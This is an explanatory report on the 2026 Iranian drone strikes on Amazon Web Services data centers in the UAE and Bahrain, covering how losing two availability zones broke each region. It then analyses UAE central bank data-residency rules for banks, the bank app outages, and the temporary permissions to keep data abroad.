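# Gulf data-residency rules and Amazon's advice to move workloads abroad after the 2026 Iranian strikes

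## The strikes, Amazon's advice and how cloud backup works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, rents out computers and storage in data centers around the world. It groups the data centers in one area into a region, which is divided into several Availability Zones. Each zone has one or more data centers, and a failure in one zone should not take down the others. In the Gulf, AWS has one region in Bahrain (ME-SOUTH-1) and another in the UAE (ME-CENTRAL-1).

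In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged data centers in both regions, and AWS advised its customers to move their workloads to other parts of the world. For many customers this was an engineering task, but banks, government agencies and health-care providers also had to check whether they were allowed to move. Many of them were subject to data-residency rules, which are legal or supervisory requirements to store certain data in a given country.

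### The strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Israel and against American allies around the Gulf. Emirati forces counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones in the first days, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

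AWS lost its first zone on Sunday 1 March, at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time. In its public status log, *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), AWS first attributed the outage to a "localized power issue". Some hours later it wrote that "objects" had struck the data center and started a fire. Firefighters had shut off both the mains and the generators, so the data center had no backup power.

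A second UAE zone failed about 17 hours later, on the morning of 2 March, at almost the same time as a zone in Bahrain. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's copy of the Bahrain log, records the first sign of trouble there at 05:56 UTC. IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a similar copy of the UAE log, records the new fault there at 05:59. That night AWS attributed the failures to drones that had struck two of its UAE facilities directly and to another strike that had landed close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it.

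It is uncertain whether Iran was aiming at Amazon in those first days. The Iranian news agency Fars claimed that Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that AWS declined to comment on the claim. The strike was a near miss, which casts some doubt on the claim. Still, the claim mattered to anyone planning backups, since an attacker who wants a data center out of action is likely to try again.

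AWS's service in Bahrain was disrupted a second time on 23-24 March. AWS confirmed the disruption to the news agency AFP and blamed the conflict, but did not give a location or describe the damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported the same day that the public log had no new entry and that nobody had confirmed a new strike.

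*Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a running log by the database company MongoDB, gives a fuller picture of those weeks. MongoDB is an AWS customer and runs its Atlas service partly on AWS machines. On 25 March it still described one Bahrain zone as impaired. A day later it warned that databases in the region might not work normally and that customers could not modify them. By 1 April it called them "not operational", with no way to move them elsewhere or restore them from backups.

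Another strike came that same day. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites local reports that Iranian missiles struck a site in Hamala that belongs to Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecoms company, and also houses AWS equipment. According to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026), Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, and the link to Amazon came from a single person who spoke to the Financial Times. AWS later dated the loss of its second Bahrain zone to April, which is consistent with this strike, but it did not name a strike, and MongoDB's entries suggest that the region was already failing some days earlier.

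On 30 April AWS said that the Bahrain region was unavailable and that the UAE region could not support applications reliably. It expected to need several months to restore normal operations. In September, when it gave up on recovering some of the data, it also listed the third UAE zone as affected, though that zone had run normally in early March. It did not say when or why this changed.

A ceasefire had ended by July. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify the claim, according to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026). *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that the Guards called the site the "digital eye" of US Central Command. AWS's log has no July entry, and its September account of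 the Bahrain damage mentions only March and April. Any July strike would have hit a region that customers had been unable to use since the spring.

### Why losing a second zone broke the region

Zones protect against ordinary accidents. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, a customer running the same program in two can continue in the other. This worked on 1 March. After the first strike, AWS wrote that customers who had spread their applications across zones were unaffected. AWS designed its main storage service, S3, to operate across the whole region and withstand the total loss of one zone. S3 ran normally until the second zone failed.

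After that, attempts to store or fetch data in S3 failed at high rates. Customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region, although servers already running in the third zone should have kept running. The web console and command-line tools customers use to manage their systems also faltered, just when people needed them to get their data out. By 3 March, software changes had made it possible to store and retrieve new files, but full access to files from before the strikes depended on repairing the damaged sites.

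The design depends on zones failing independently. Suppose, hypothetically, that each zone is out of service one day in a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, any two zones will be out together one day in a million. But an air campaign can disable both zones, so the odds can't be multiplied this way. The chance of losing both can then come close to the chance of the campaign itself.

Repair time also matters. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, an analysis for the research firm TeleGeography, calls the strikes simultaneous, but they were 17 hours apart. The gap made no difference because a bombed building can stay out of use for months, so the two failures still overlapped. It may even have misled customers, because on the afternoon of 1 March AWS was advising them to use the region's other two zones, one of which failed less than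 a day later.

### Copies in another region

Data survives the loss of a whole region only if there is a copy in another region, and, as Christian writes, customers are responsible for their own remote backups. AWS automatically spreads S3 data across zones within a region, but it copies the data to another country only if the customer sets that up and pays for it. On 3 March AWS was still giving customers in Bahrain instructions and a ready-made script for copying S3 data to another region. They had time to use it because most of the Bahrain region was still working. MongoDB told its customers on 2 March that those who had spread their databases over several regions might notice little or no effect.

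Disaster recovery is the set of plans, copies and standby systems an organization uses to restore a service after its main site fails. Engineers judge it by its recovery point and recovery time. The recovery point is the age of the newest surviving copy when the site fails, which determines how much recent data the organization loses. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again.

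A hypothetical clinic in Dubai copied its records abroad every night at 2 a.m. and kept its only server in the zone that caught fire at 4:30 p.m. Its newest copy was fourteen and a half hours old, so that day's appointments and test results were lost. If its staff had the system running in Frankfurt by noon the next day, the recovery time was nineteen and a half hours. Continuous copying would have cut the lost data to minutes or less, and a standby server in Frankfurt would have shortened the recovery time. Both cost more and keep patient records in Germany all year, even in peacetime, which a health regulator may object to.

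### What Amazon told its customers

AWS's advice for the UAE changed quickly as the damage became clear. The times below are in UTC, four hours behind the UAE.

| Time of the update | Zones down | Advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 13:19 | One | Use the region's other zones |
| 1 March, 20:14 | One | Consider other regions, "for customers that can" |
| 2 March, 06:46 | Two | Switch to another region, again for those who can |
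| 2 March, 14:22 | Two | Carry out disaster-recovery plans and restore from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe" |
| 3 March, 00:19 | Two | Consider backing up data now and potentially migrating, to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific |
| 3 March, 09:04 | Two | Migrate now ("strongly recommend"), to the same list of places |

After about ten hours, AWS stopped favouring Europe and told customers to choose among the three parts of the world "as appropriate for your latency and data residency requirements". Latency is the delay that distance adds to every request. AWS repeated the phrase in its migration advice later that day, and MongoDB gave its own customers almost the same wording.

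AWS wrote nothing else about the law in its public updates. It did not say which countries' rules allowed a move or whether any regulator had agreed to one, so customers had to answer the legal question themselves. There is a fair case for this, since the rules differ by sector and type of data, and a cloud provider does not know what each customer stores. But no place on AWS's list could satisfy a requirement to keep data in the UAE or Bahrain, because AWS has only one region in each country. A customer under such a requirement could wait for repairs, look for space with another provider in the same country, or ask its regulator for permission to move the data abroad.

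From the afternoon of 3 March, AWS sent updates directly to affected customers and posted nothing in its public log until 30 April. Anything it told individual banks or ministries about residency in those eight weeks is not public. In a short statement on the Bahrain disruption, Amazon asked customers to keep migrating and said a large number were already running their applications from elsewhere. It did not say how many or what kinds of customers they were.

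### What residency rules are for

The usual argument for data-residency rules starts with supervision. A central bank that needs a failing bank's ledgers immediately can send inspectors to a data center in its own country. If the ledgers are stored abroad, it may have to ask for help from a foreign government or a company subject to one.

Confidentiality is another reason for data-residency rules. Local law requires banks and hospitals to keep customers' and patients' information confidential, and a local court can enforce that duty more easily when the data and the people handling it are within its jurisdiction.

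Governments also want to keep records away from foreign courts, which can order a company on their territory to hand over what it stores. Storing records locally gives less protection when the provider is American, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, wherever the company stores it, including in the Gulf.

All of this assumes that the data center is still standing. Christian describes customers under residency rules as trapped in March because they could not legally move their data to a working region abroad and had to wait out the downtime. That description is too sweeping, at least for the UAE's banks, because the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) gave temporary permissions. It also treats all residency rules as the same. A rule can forbid foreign copies outright, allow them if the regulator gives a no-objection (a written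 statement that it does not object), or require only that one full copy stay in the country.

The UAE and Bahrain are so small that one air campaign can destroy every copy of a bank's records within either country. A copy in Frankfurt or Mumbai would survive, but the bank may need permission to make it, and that permission has to come before the disks at home are destroyed.

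## The UAE rule on where banks keep customer data

Banks in the UAE that wanted to follow Amazon's advice first had to check the *Outsourcing Regulation for Banks* (Circular 14/2021), which the Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) issued on 31 May 2021. The regulation governs what banks may outsource, and its Article 6 covers outsourcing abroad. Banks had until the end of 2023 to bring older contracts into line, so by the time of the drone strikes in 2026, every outsourcing contract of a bank under CBUAE supervision had to comply.

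The regulation defines outsourcing as any agreement for another party to do, on an ongoing basis, something the bank does or could do itself. Renting servers from Amazon fits this definition. So does running the bank's ledger in its parent company's data center, because related companies count as other parties.

### What Article 6 requires

Under Article 6.1, a bank must continuously maintain and store its Master System of Record in the UAE. This is all the data the bank needs for its core activities, which include serving customers, managing risk and complying with the law. It includes account balances, loan contracts and all Confidential Data, meaning account or other data about a customer whom someone with access to the data could identify.

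Article 6.1 specifies where banks must keep one full set of records, but it does not forbid them to keep a second set elsewhere. If it did, Article 6.3, which sets the terms for sharing customers' data abroad, would make little sense.

Article 6.2 makes an exception for branches of foreign banks. With CBUAE approval, the Dubai branch of a London bank, for example, can run on the system in London and keep only a copy in the UAE, as long as it updates the copy at least daily. During the attacks of March 2026, Emirati banks had to keep their main records in the UAE. A branch with that approval would have kept running on the London system even if a drone had destroyed its UAE copy.

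Article 6.3 requires a bank to get the CBUAE's approval and the customer's written consent before sharing Confidential Data abroad. The customer must also acknowledge in writing that the data may be accessed in foreign legal proceedings. Storing a backup abroad probably counts as "sharing", since Article 5.1 uses the same word for passing data to any service provider.

Articles 6.4 and 6.6 exclude some countries altogether. A bank may not share Confidential Data with a provider based in a country that cannot protect it as well as the UAE would, and the test applies to every country relevant to the contract. For a backup with Amazon in Frankfurt, the test probably covers the United States as well as Germany. A bank also may not store data in a country whose secrecy or other laws would limit supervisors' access to what they need.

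The regulation does not name any of these countries. Simmons & Simmons' *New Outsourcing Regulation for Banks Operating within the UAE* (2021) pointed out that it was unclear who would judge whether a country's protection was good enough. The law firm expected the CBUAE to draw up a list. In March 2026, when banks were asking to use recovery sites abroad, the CBUAE had still not told them which countries it preferred, according to the trade publication Unlock Blockchain.

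Article 6.7 requires banks to consider whether political, economic or legal changes could stop a provider outside the UAE from meeting its contract. They must manage that risk by choosing providers and countries carefully and by planning for interruptions. Article 6 does not require banks to consider war or unrest inside the UAE, though other parts of the regulation require disaster-recovery plans for critical outsourced functions, wherever the provider is.

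### A second rule, and a stricter reading

The Central Bank of the UAE also has consumer protection standards, which apply to all the firms it licenses, including insurers and payment companies. One chapter, *Consumer Data Protection*, requires firms to store all consumer and transaction data in the UAE and keep a backup in a separate location. It is unclear whether the backup must also be in the UAE. The chapter sets no minimum distance between the two locations, so a bank might have met the requirement by keeping its backup in a second zone of Amazon's UAE region.

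Read strictly, this could mean that no copy may leave the country. In April 2026, weeks after the strikes, the CBUAE ordered banks to stop serving customers over WhatsApp and similar apps, according to The Law Reporters' *UAE Bars Banks From Using WhatsApp For Financial Services, Customer Data Exchange* (2026). The order gives the strict reading some support, because one of the CBUAE's reasons was that the apps may store customers' information abroad. According to The Paypers' *UAE bans messaging apps for banking services and data*, the CBUAE saw this as a potential violation of rules that keep all such data in the country. However, a bank that uses WhatsApp sends data abroad without asking the CBUAE, so the ban also fits a rule that allows foreign copies with permission.

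Lawyers at GLA & Co prefer the permission reading. Writing for the legal publisher Chambers and Partners, they call the framework a "permissions-and-controls model" and advise banks to clear any foreign processing of confidential data with the CBUAE in advance. They explain that the UAE's general data-protection law does not apply to banking data that has its own legislation. They also toned down earlier wording that had presented the Master System of Record as a strict residency requirement. Their reading fits the text well on copies but is too relaxed on the master record, because Article 6.1 is a plain requirement. The CBUAE kept that requirement in its 2026 regulation on operational risk, according to Crowe's *UAE Central Bank Operational Risk Management Regulation* (2026).

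### Asking the central bank, and the price of not asking

Apart from the approval for sharing data abroad, Article 8 requires a bank to get a no-objection from the CBUAE before it outsources any material activity, even to a company in the UAE. An activity is material if its disruption could significantly affect the bank's business or its ability to manage risks. Hosting customer accounts meets this definition.

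Under Article 8, the CBUAE will also generally not let banks outsource core banking activities, or functions such as risk management and compliance. Many banks run on rented cloud servers, so the CBUAE presumably distinguishes between renting computers and outsourcing banking itself.

The accompanying Standards, in the *Other Regulations* part of the Central Bank of the UAE's (CBUAE) online rulebook, list what a bank must submit. The bank must describe the activity, summarize how material and risky it is, report on its checks of the provider, and give an overview of closely related contracts. It must also confirm that the plan complies with the regulation and that its internal audit and compliance departments agree, and provide evidence that its board or a board committee has approved. The CBUAE then either grants the no-objection or asks for more information. The Standards set no deadline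 for its answer and encourage banks to discuss their plans early to avoid delays.

A bank that skips these steps risks heavy penalties. The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (6) of 2025 Regarding the Central Bank* (2025) allows the CBUAE to caution a bank that breaks the law or any CBUAE regulation, fine it up to 1 billion dirhams (about $272 million) or, in the worst case, revoke its license. A bank that copied its records abroad in an emergency and asked permission afterwards would have had to rely on the CBUAE's leniency.

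The same law makes all customer data confidential. Article 147 forbids a bank to disclose it to any third party without the customer's consent, and anyone who does so intentionally faces prison, a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 dirhams, or both. The manager in charge faces the same penalties if he knew of the violation or negligently caused it. The duty depends on who sees the data, so it applies whether the bank uses an Amazon data center in the UAE or one in Germany.

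The law dates from September 2025 and gave firms a year to adapt, so the strikes fell in the transition period. Banks still had to follow the 2021 regulation during that period, because Article 183 keeps older CBUAE regulations in force until the CBUAE replaces them.

### Four designs

Suppose an Emirati bank runs its core system in Amazon's UAE region and wants to survive losing that region. It could consider four designs.

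| Design | Master record in the UAE (Article 6.1) | Permissions needed | Does encryption change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second data center in the UAE | Yes | No-objection, if another company runs it | No |
| Encrypted backup in Frankfurt | Yes, while the original exists | CBUAE approval, customers' written consent, and probably a no-objection | Probably not |
| Standby system in Mumbai | Yes, until the standby takes over | The same as for Frankfurt | No |
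| Whole master record abroad | No, so the design is barred | The regulation offers Emirati banks no way to apply | No |

The second data center is legally the easiest option, but it is within range of the same drones as the first. If the bank owns the site and runs it with its own staff, it is not outsourcing. If it rents space from another cloud company in the UAE, it needs a no-objection, but it does not need consent to send data abroad.

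A bank that backs up customer data in Frankfurt keeps the original in the UAE and sends the copy to Germany under Article 6.3. Articles 6.4 and 6.6 do not obviously exclude Germany, but the CBUAE would make the final decision.

An encrypted backup probably still counts as Confidential Data. The bank's lawyers could reasonably argue otherwise, because the definition depends partly on whether someone with access to the data could identify the customer, and Amazon could not do so if only the bank held the key. But the argument is weak, because the bank can still identify its customers from the backup, which would be useless otherwise. The CBUAE's consumer standards also require encryption whenever a firm keeps personal data outside its own network, without releasing the firm from any other duty, and Article 6 has no exemption for encrypted data. The regulation makes a department of the CBUAE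 the authority on what its provisions mean, so the bank would still have to ask that department.

Keeping the encryption key in the UAE might make the CBUAE more willing to approve a backup in Frankfurt. But if the only copy of the key is in the building that burns down, the bank can't decrypt the backup.

A standby system in Mumbai needs the same permissions. Encryption helps even less here, because a working system has to decrypt the accounts it processes.

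Compliance becomes harder once the standby takes over, because new payments then reach Mumbai first. If the bank can send them back at once to a working site in the UAE, it can argue that it still maintains a full record there. If it has no working site in the UAE, it is in breach of Article 6.1 until it rebuilds one. Strictly speaking, the drone strikes would have put the bank in breach even if it had not switched to the standby, since Article 6 makes no exception for emergencies.

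The regulation bars only one design outright, which is moving the whole master record abroad. Articles 6.2 and 6.3 both provide for CBUAE approval and Article 6.1 does not, which suggests that the CBUAE deliberately left out an approval option there. The CBUAE could presumably relax its own regulation, but a bank could not plan on that. Separately, Article 179 of the 2025 law makes it a crime to send abroad a document that relates to a matter the CBUAE is examining.

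### Whether a bank could have moved its data in time

For Emirati banks, Christian's claim that regulated customers "couldn't legally move their data" is true of the master record but not of copies, which the regulation allows banks to keep abroad with approval and consent. Amazon reads the rules in much the same way, and the AWS compliance page for the UAE describes them as a framework for financial firms planning to "use cloud services or offshore data". Amazon sells both, so it has a commercial interest in reading the rules permissively.

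Christian's description was nearly accurate in the first hours, though, for a bank that had made no preparations. Such a bank would have had 17 hours between the two zone failures, starting on a Sunday afternoon, to get the CBUAE's approval, probably a no-objection as well, and the agreement of its board, auditors and compliance department.

This was difficult but possible. The CBUAE could answer as quickly as it liked, and Article 9.4 already required banks to notify it immediately of any serious problem with an outsourced activity, so they should already have been in contact. Unlock Blockchain reported that the CBUAE went on to consider requests for recovery sites abroad case by case that month. A bank that was refused could presumably have appealed to the committee that hears complaints against CBUAE decisions, but the 2025 law sets no deadline for the committee's ruling, so an appeal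 was unlikely to help while the region was failing.

Customers' consent was the bigger obstacle. A bank could not get consent from a million customers overnight, especially while its app was down, so it would have needed to get it earlier, for example when customers opened their accounts. The required form of consent was already unclear in 2021, when Simmons & Simmons warned that banks would probably bury it in long terms of use unless the CBUAE insisted on express consent.

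Even a bank that asks for consent in good time may not get it from every customer. Under the Central Bank of the UAE's consumer standards, a bank that asks customers for consent to share their data must tell them that they may refuse. If 5% of a million customers refused, the copy in Frankfurt would lack 50,000 accounts. The bank could not simply switch to that copy, because the sender's or recipient's account would be missing for many payments.

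The CBUAE probably could have waived the extra consent required for sharing data abroad in an emergency, because that requirement comes from its own regulation, though the regulation does not provide for a waiver. The CBUAE cannot waive the secrecy duty in the 2025 law, but a bank that already kept its data with Amazon in the UAE had presumably dealt with that duty, so only the extra consent remained.

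A bank that applied in 2024 could have collected consent over the following year and had an approved copy in Frankfurt long before the war. The Standards required some planning of this kind. For every activity they outsourced, banks needed a fallback, such as another provider or a plan to bring the work back in-house.

It is less certain that the CBUAE would have agreed. Executives at two banks told Unlock Blockchain that financial institutions had previously asked for permission to rely on recovery sites abroad as a precaution. The publication also describes a long-standing preference in the UAE for keeping critical banking systems in the country. The March permissions were reported as news, which suggests that such approvals had not been routine. There are no public figures on how many banks applied before the war or how many the CBUAE turned down.

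Christian's claim may be more accurate for payment companies and other financial firms. The consumer standards apply to them too, but Circular 14/2021, which includes a procedure for approving transfers abroad, applies only to banks. The Central Bank of the UAE also has a separate standard that requires another class of licensed firm to keep its customer and transaction database in the UAE.

### The financial free zones

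Circular 14/2021 does not apply to firms licensed in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) or Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), which are financial free zones with their own regulators. The Legal 500's *Banking & Finance* (2026) counts the two zones and the rest of the country as three independent jurisdictions for financial services. Article 2 of the 2025 law expressly excludes the zones from the CBUAE's rules.

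The DIFC has no separate rules on cloud services, according to Baker McKenzie's *DIFC (United Arab Emirates)*, but firms there must follow their regulator's general rules on material outsourcing. Firms in ADGM come under its Data Protection Regulations 2021 and its own banking secrecy rules, according to AWS. Both zones let firms transfer personal data only to countries with equivalent protection, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Gulf Data Centre Opportunity and Legal Landscape in the GCC* (2026). A firm in either zone that wants a backup in Frankfurt would have to check that Germany qualifies, but it would not need the CBUAE's approval.

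Which rules apply therefore depends on the firm's license. If a mainland bank and a DIFC firm had both had servers in the same burning building on 1 March, only the bank would have had to ask the CBUAE before copying its customers' data to Germany. A group with businesses in both places has to follow both sets of rules. An Emirati bank probably could not avoid Article 6 by passing its data to a DIFC subsidiary, because the regulation applies to the whole group and treats a contract with a related company as outsourcing.

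## UAE banks in March 2026 and the central bank's temporary permissions

On Monday 2 March, the day a second zone of Amazon's UAE region failed, customers of four large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. The four were First Abu Dhabi Bank (FAB), the country's largest lender by assets; Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB), the third-largest; Emirates NBD, the biggest bank in Dubai; and its subsidiary Emirates Islamic. Only ADCB has said how long its outage lasted, and none publicly blamed Amazon.

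### What failed at each bank

| Bank | What customers could not use normally | How long | Cause the bank gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADCB | Mobile app and contact center | About 48 hours | A "region-wide IT disruption" |
| FAB | Digital banking, including the app | Not public | None |
| Emirates NBD | Phone banking and WhatsApp banking | Not public | None |
| Emirates Islamic | Phone banking and some digital services | Not public | None |

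During the disruption, ADCB directed customers to its website, branches, ATMs and WhatsApp service (Khan, 2026, *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted*). They could make domestic and international transfers on the website, and domestic ones also through Aani, a payment app that ADCB does not run. Customers who knew their website password could therefore still pay the rent, but those who used only the phone app, or needed to speak to somebody, were stuck. WhatsApp may not be available in a future outage, because in April the CBUAE ordered banks to stop using it.

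On 4 March, ADCB (2026) announced that its app was working again after about 48 hours. Some minor features were still missing and the contact center was not yet back to full capacity, so full recovery took longer. The bank said its web banking, cards, ATMs and corporate platforms had worked throughout. Some press reports say "online banking" was also disrupted, but they seem to mean the app.

ADCB also said the disruption had not compromised customers' data or accounts. It did not give a recovery point, so it is not public whether the bank had to re-enter or reconstruct any recent transactions. There is also no public count of the customers affected. About 1.9 million people, 93% of ADCB's customers, had registered for its mobile or internet banking by the end of 2025, according to The National's *Banks can't afford to fall behind on AI*. That is an upper limit on the number affected, since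 many of them will not have opened the app in those two days.

The other three banks published much less. Emirates NBD told Khan that its phone and WhatsApp services "may experience temporary delays", but Khan reported that customers could not get through to phone banking at all. A notice in FAB's app mentioned an "intermittent service disruption". Khan wrote in *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption* that services at the affected banks were slowly returning by the time ADCB's app came back. Khan had asked FAB, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic for further comment, but none of them appears to have given a date for full restoration.

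### Whether Amazon's outage was the cause

ADCB blamed a "region-wide IT disruption", which may have been literally true, since an entire AWS region was failing. But Kalia and Al Sayegh, reporting for Reuters on 2 March, noted that the bank did not say whether its fault was related to Amazon's data centers. In late August, The National still described the link as unclear.

Alaan, a payments company smaller than the banks, briefly displayed a message blaming a "critical AWS outage", according to *Banking app outages hit customers* (O'Donnell, 2026). O'Donnell also attributes the banks' outages to the drone strikes, but quotes no bank saying so.

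Even so, Amazon's outage probably caused the trouble at three of the four banks. Start Magazine's *The Emirates shift data traffic abroad after the attack on AWS facilities*, which draws on Reuters, lists ADCB, FAB and Emirates Islamic among the institutions affected and reports that all three run internal systems and digital services on AWS. The timing also fits, though loosely. A bank with systems spread across Amazon's zones should have got through Sunday's failure and lost service on Monday, when the second zone went down, and the reports of trouble start on Monday. But no bank has published the hour its services failed, and a fault on Sunday evening might have gone unreported until the next morning.

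The case is weaker for Emirates NBD, which is not on Start Magazine's list and acknowledged problems only with phone and WhatsApp banking. Those services may depend on other suppliers.

ADCB had a longer outage in July, separate from the one in March and not caused by Iran. On 1 July it told customers that all its services were unavailable, and two days later it was blaming "essential system maintenance", according to The National's *ADCB services remain disrupted as several branches extend hours to help customers* (2026). Some customers suspected that the bank's new app was the cause. On 6 July, ADCB (2026) described an intermittent "technology-related disruption" over the past week, which had lasted a few hours on each affected day and mostly hit payments and transfers in the app. The disruption had ended for most customers two weeks before the Revolutionary Guards claimed their July strike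 on Amazon in Bahrain.

### "Without disruption nationwide"

The day after ADCB restored its app, the central bank's governor, Khaled Mohamed Balama, said that banks, financial institutions and insurers were operating normally and serving the public "without disruption nationwide", and that banking and payment systems continued to operate "with full efficiency and stability", according to the CBUAE's *The UAE Banking and Financial Sector is Resilient, Strong, Stable* (2026). He did not mention the outages, Amazon or any permission to use data centers abroad.

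The governor's statement that banks were operating normally was wrong as a description of that week. A day earlier, ADCB had apologized to its customers for two days without an app. Nagraj's *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says* reported the governor's words alongside the outages at all four banks.

The governor's statement is harder to check as a description of Thursday 5 March alone. ADCB's services were mostly back, and FAB's condition that day is unknown. On a more generous reading, the governor meant the financial system as a whole. Nobody reported a failure of the national payment system, ADCB's branches and cash machines had kept working, and most of the statement is about capital and liquidity. A central banker in the first week of a war also has good reason to worry about a run on deposits and choose his words accordingly. But his description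 would not have matched the experience of a customer locked out of an account, or of a bank then asking the CBUAE for permission to run its systems from another country.

The Central Bank of the UAE maintained its position. On 17 March its board found that the financial system had shown resilience "without any material impact" on banks, according to *CBUAE Board Reviews Strength and Resilience of the UAE's Financial System* (2026).

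### What the central bank allowed

By 10 March the CBUAE was letting banks use data centers abroad. The text of the permissions is not public, so their content can only be inferred from what bankers told the press.

Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026) cited a report in The Banker, a trade magazine, that the CBUAE had issued short-term no-objection certificates allowing banks to move "some data" offshore. Semafor added that no other Gulf country had similarly loosened its rules.

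Unlock Blockchain, citing unnamed bank executives, described a more limited permission under which a bank could ask to activate a disaster-recovery site abroad "when necessary". The CBUAE would decide each request separately, including the choice of country. It had not permanently changed its policy.

The best confirmation came from Abdul Aziz Al Ghurair, chairman of the Dubai bank Mashreq and of the UAE Banks Federation, the industry's association. At a press briefing on 13 May, he said that the central bank "gave us relief to store some of the data outside" the country, according to The National (2026). He said the relief was temporary and that the strike on the data center had triggered it. He spent much of the briefing arguing that the war had hardly hurt the banks, so he had little reason to invent an emergency measure.

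All three accounts describe a temporary permission, and Semafor and Al Ghurair both limit it to some of the data. The accounts differ on what the permission allowed. Semafor writes of moving data, which suggests that records could leave the country. Unlock Blockchain's executives had in mind a standby site that a bank switches on if its main one fails. Al Ghurair's version is between the two, with banks able to send data out and bring it back so that "in case of crisis, you have an alternative solution running".

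Article 6 of the 2021 regulation lets banks keep copies abroad with approval but requires the master record to stay in the UAE. If the certificates covered only copies and standby sites, the CBUAE may have just used its existing approval procedure much faster and more generously than before, without suspending any rule. That would also explain why it had no new policy to announce. If the certificates allowed a bank to run for a time with no full record in the UAE, the CBUAE waived that requirement. Al Ghurair's word "relief" suggests a waiver, but bankers use the word loosely, and none of the accounts shows which happened.

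The only detail about the permissions' conditions comes from Al Ghurair, who mentioned weekly monitoring. He did not say whether banks had to report every week which records they held abroad, or whether the CBUAE checked for itself. The permissions may also have carried other conditions one would expect, such as encryption, a deadline for deleting the foreign copy or guaranteed access for inspectors, but nobody has described them.

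The 2021 regulation requires customers' written consent as well as the CBUAE's approval, but nobody has mentioned that consent. The CBUAE may have waived the requirement, or the banks may have relied on consent that customers had already given in their terms of use. Or the banks may have sent only anonymous data abroad, which would have been of little use for recovery. Customers of the four banks currently have no way of knowing whether their records left the country that spring.

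The permissions were separate from the relief package that the CBUAE's board approved on 17 March. Alvarez & Marsal's *CBUAE Resilience Package* (2026), a consultancy's summary for bank boards, lists liquidity support, lower capital buffers, more lenient loan classification and an expectation that banks keep lending, but nothing on where banks may keep their data. The consultancy advised any bank that could not switch to a site outside the region to take the matter to its board, which suggests that some still could not in late March.

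### Which banks used the permissions

No bank has publicly said that it moved data abroad under one of these certificates. Semafor's headline describes UAE banks as moving their data, but the article reports only that the CBUAE allowed them to. Al Ghurair did not say what Mashreq, his own bank, had done.

Start Magazine relays a Reuters report from the first week of March that companies hit by the Amazon outage were working to redirect their traffic out of the region temporarily, preferably to India and Singapore. This is weak evidence about banks, because the companies could have been in any line of business and redirecting traffic is different from moving stored records. A delivery firm can send its users to servers in Mumbai and leave its archive where it is, but a bank needs its balances there too.

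ADCB is the most likely early user of the permissions, because it recovered while Amazon's UAE region was still badly damaged and thanked the CBUAE for its "guidance and support". But banks thank their regulator in most circumstances, and ADCB could also have restored its app in Amazon's surviving zone or in another data center in the UAE. The permissions may not have existed by 4 March, since the first dated report of them is from 10 March.

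Al Ghurair's account suggests that a bank that had not prepared was unlikely to move abroad within 48 hours. He said a bank needs storage, a contract with a third party, a facility in the other country and a server there, and "if you want it overnight, it comes at a cost". He was describing a bank that sets up its own equipment, whereas one that already rents from Amazon can hire servers in Mumbai within minutes but still has to get its data there. Copying 20 terabytes of records over a connection that carries one gigabit per second takes about 44 hours, and the bank must then test whether its app works with the copy. In the first days of March, many customers could not fetch their older files from Amazon's storage at all, and a certificate from the central bank could not help a bank whose only copy was in a building without power.

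The permissions were therefore most useful to banks that already had a copy somewhere safe, and as protection against future strikes. Al Ghurair seems to have seen them as protection. In May he was still talking about banks being allowed "to explore hosting a lot of stuff outside", which suggests that the migration was not finished.

The earlier, precautionary requests that Unlock Blockchain's executives mentioned may not all date from before the war. The executives said institutions had asked "even if their systems were not directly affected", which makes more sense if at least some of the requests came after the drone strikes, from banks that had escaped damage.

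The evidence that older backups abroad helped is somewhat better. Arab News' *Gulf banks resilient for now, but prolonged conflict raises risks* (2026) quotes the rating agency S&P as understanding that "a few banks" in the Gulf had data centers and backups outside the region, where regulators permitted them. Insurance Journal's *Gulf Banks Face $307 Billion Deposit Flight Risk if War Worsens* (2026) reports that this helped limit the impact of the strikes. S&P was writing about six countries and the reports name no bank, so these backups may all have belonged to banks outside the UAE. S&P also said that several lenders run more than one data center and can switch between them, which may have mattered just as much.

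The CBUAE has not published how many banks applied to keep data abroad, how many requests it refused or how many countries it accepted. It did publish figures on its loan relief, which by 1 May had given deferrals or other concessions to 60,559 individuals, 4,335 small and medium-sized firms and 485 larger companies.

### How long the permissions lasted

The certificates were "short-term", but no report gives their length in days. On 13 May Al Ghurair described the relief as still available to banks and the weekly monitoring as under way. So the CBUAE either issued certificates for more than two months, renewed them, or kept granting new ones. Al Ghurair said the loan relief would run until June and then come up for review, but The National reports no end date for the data relief.

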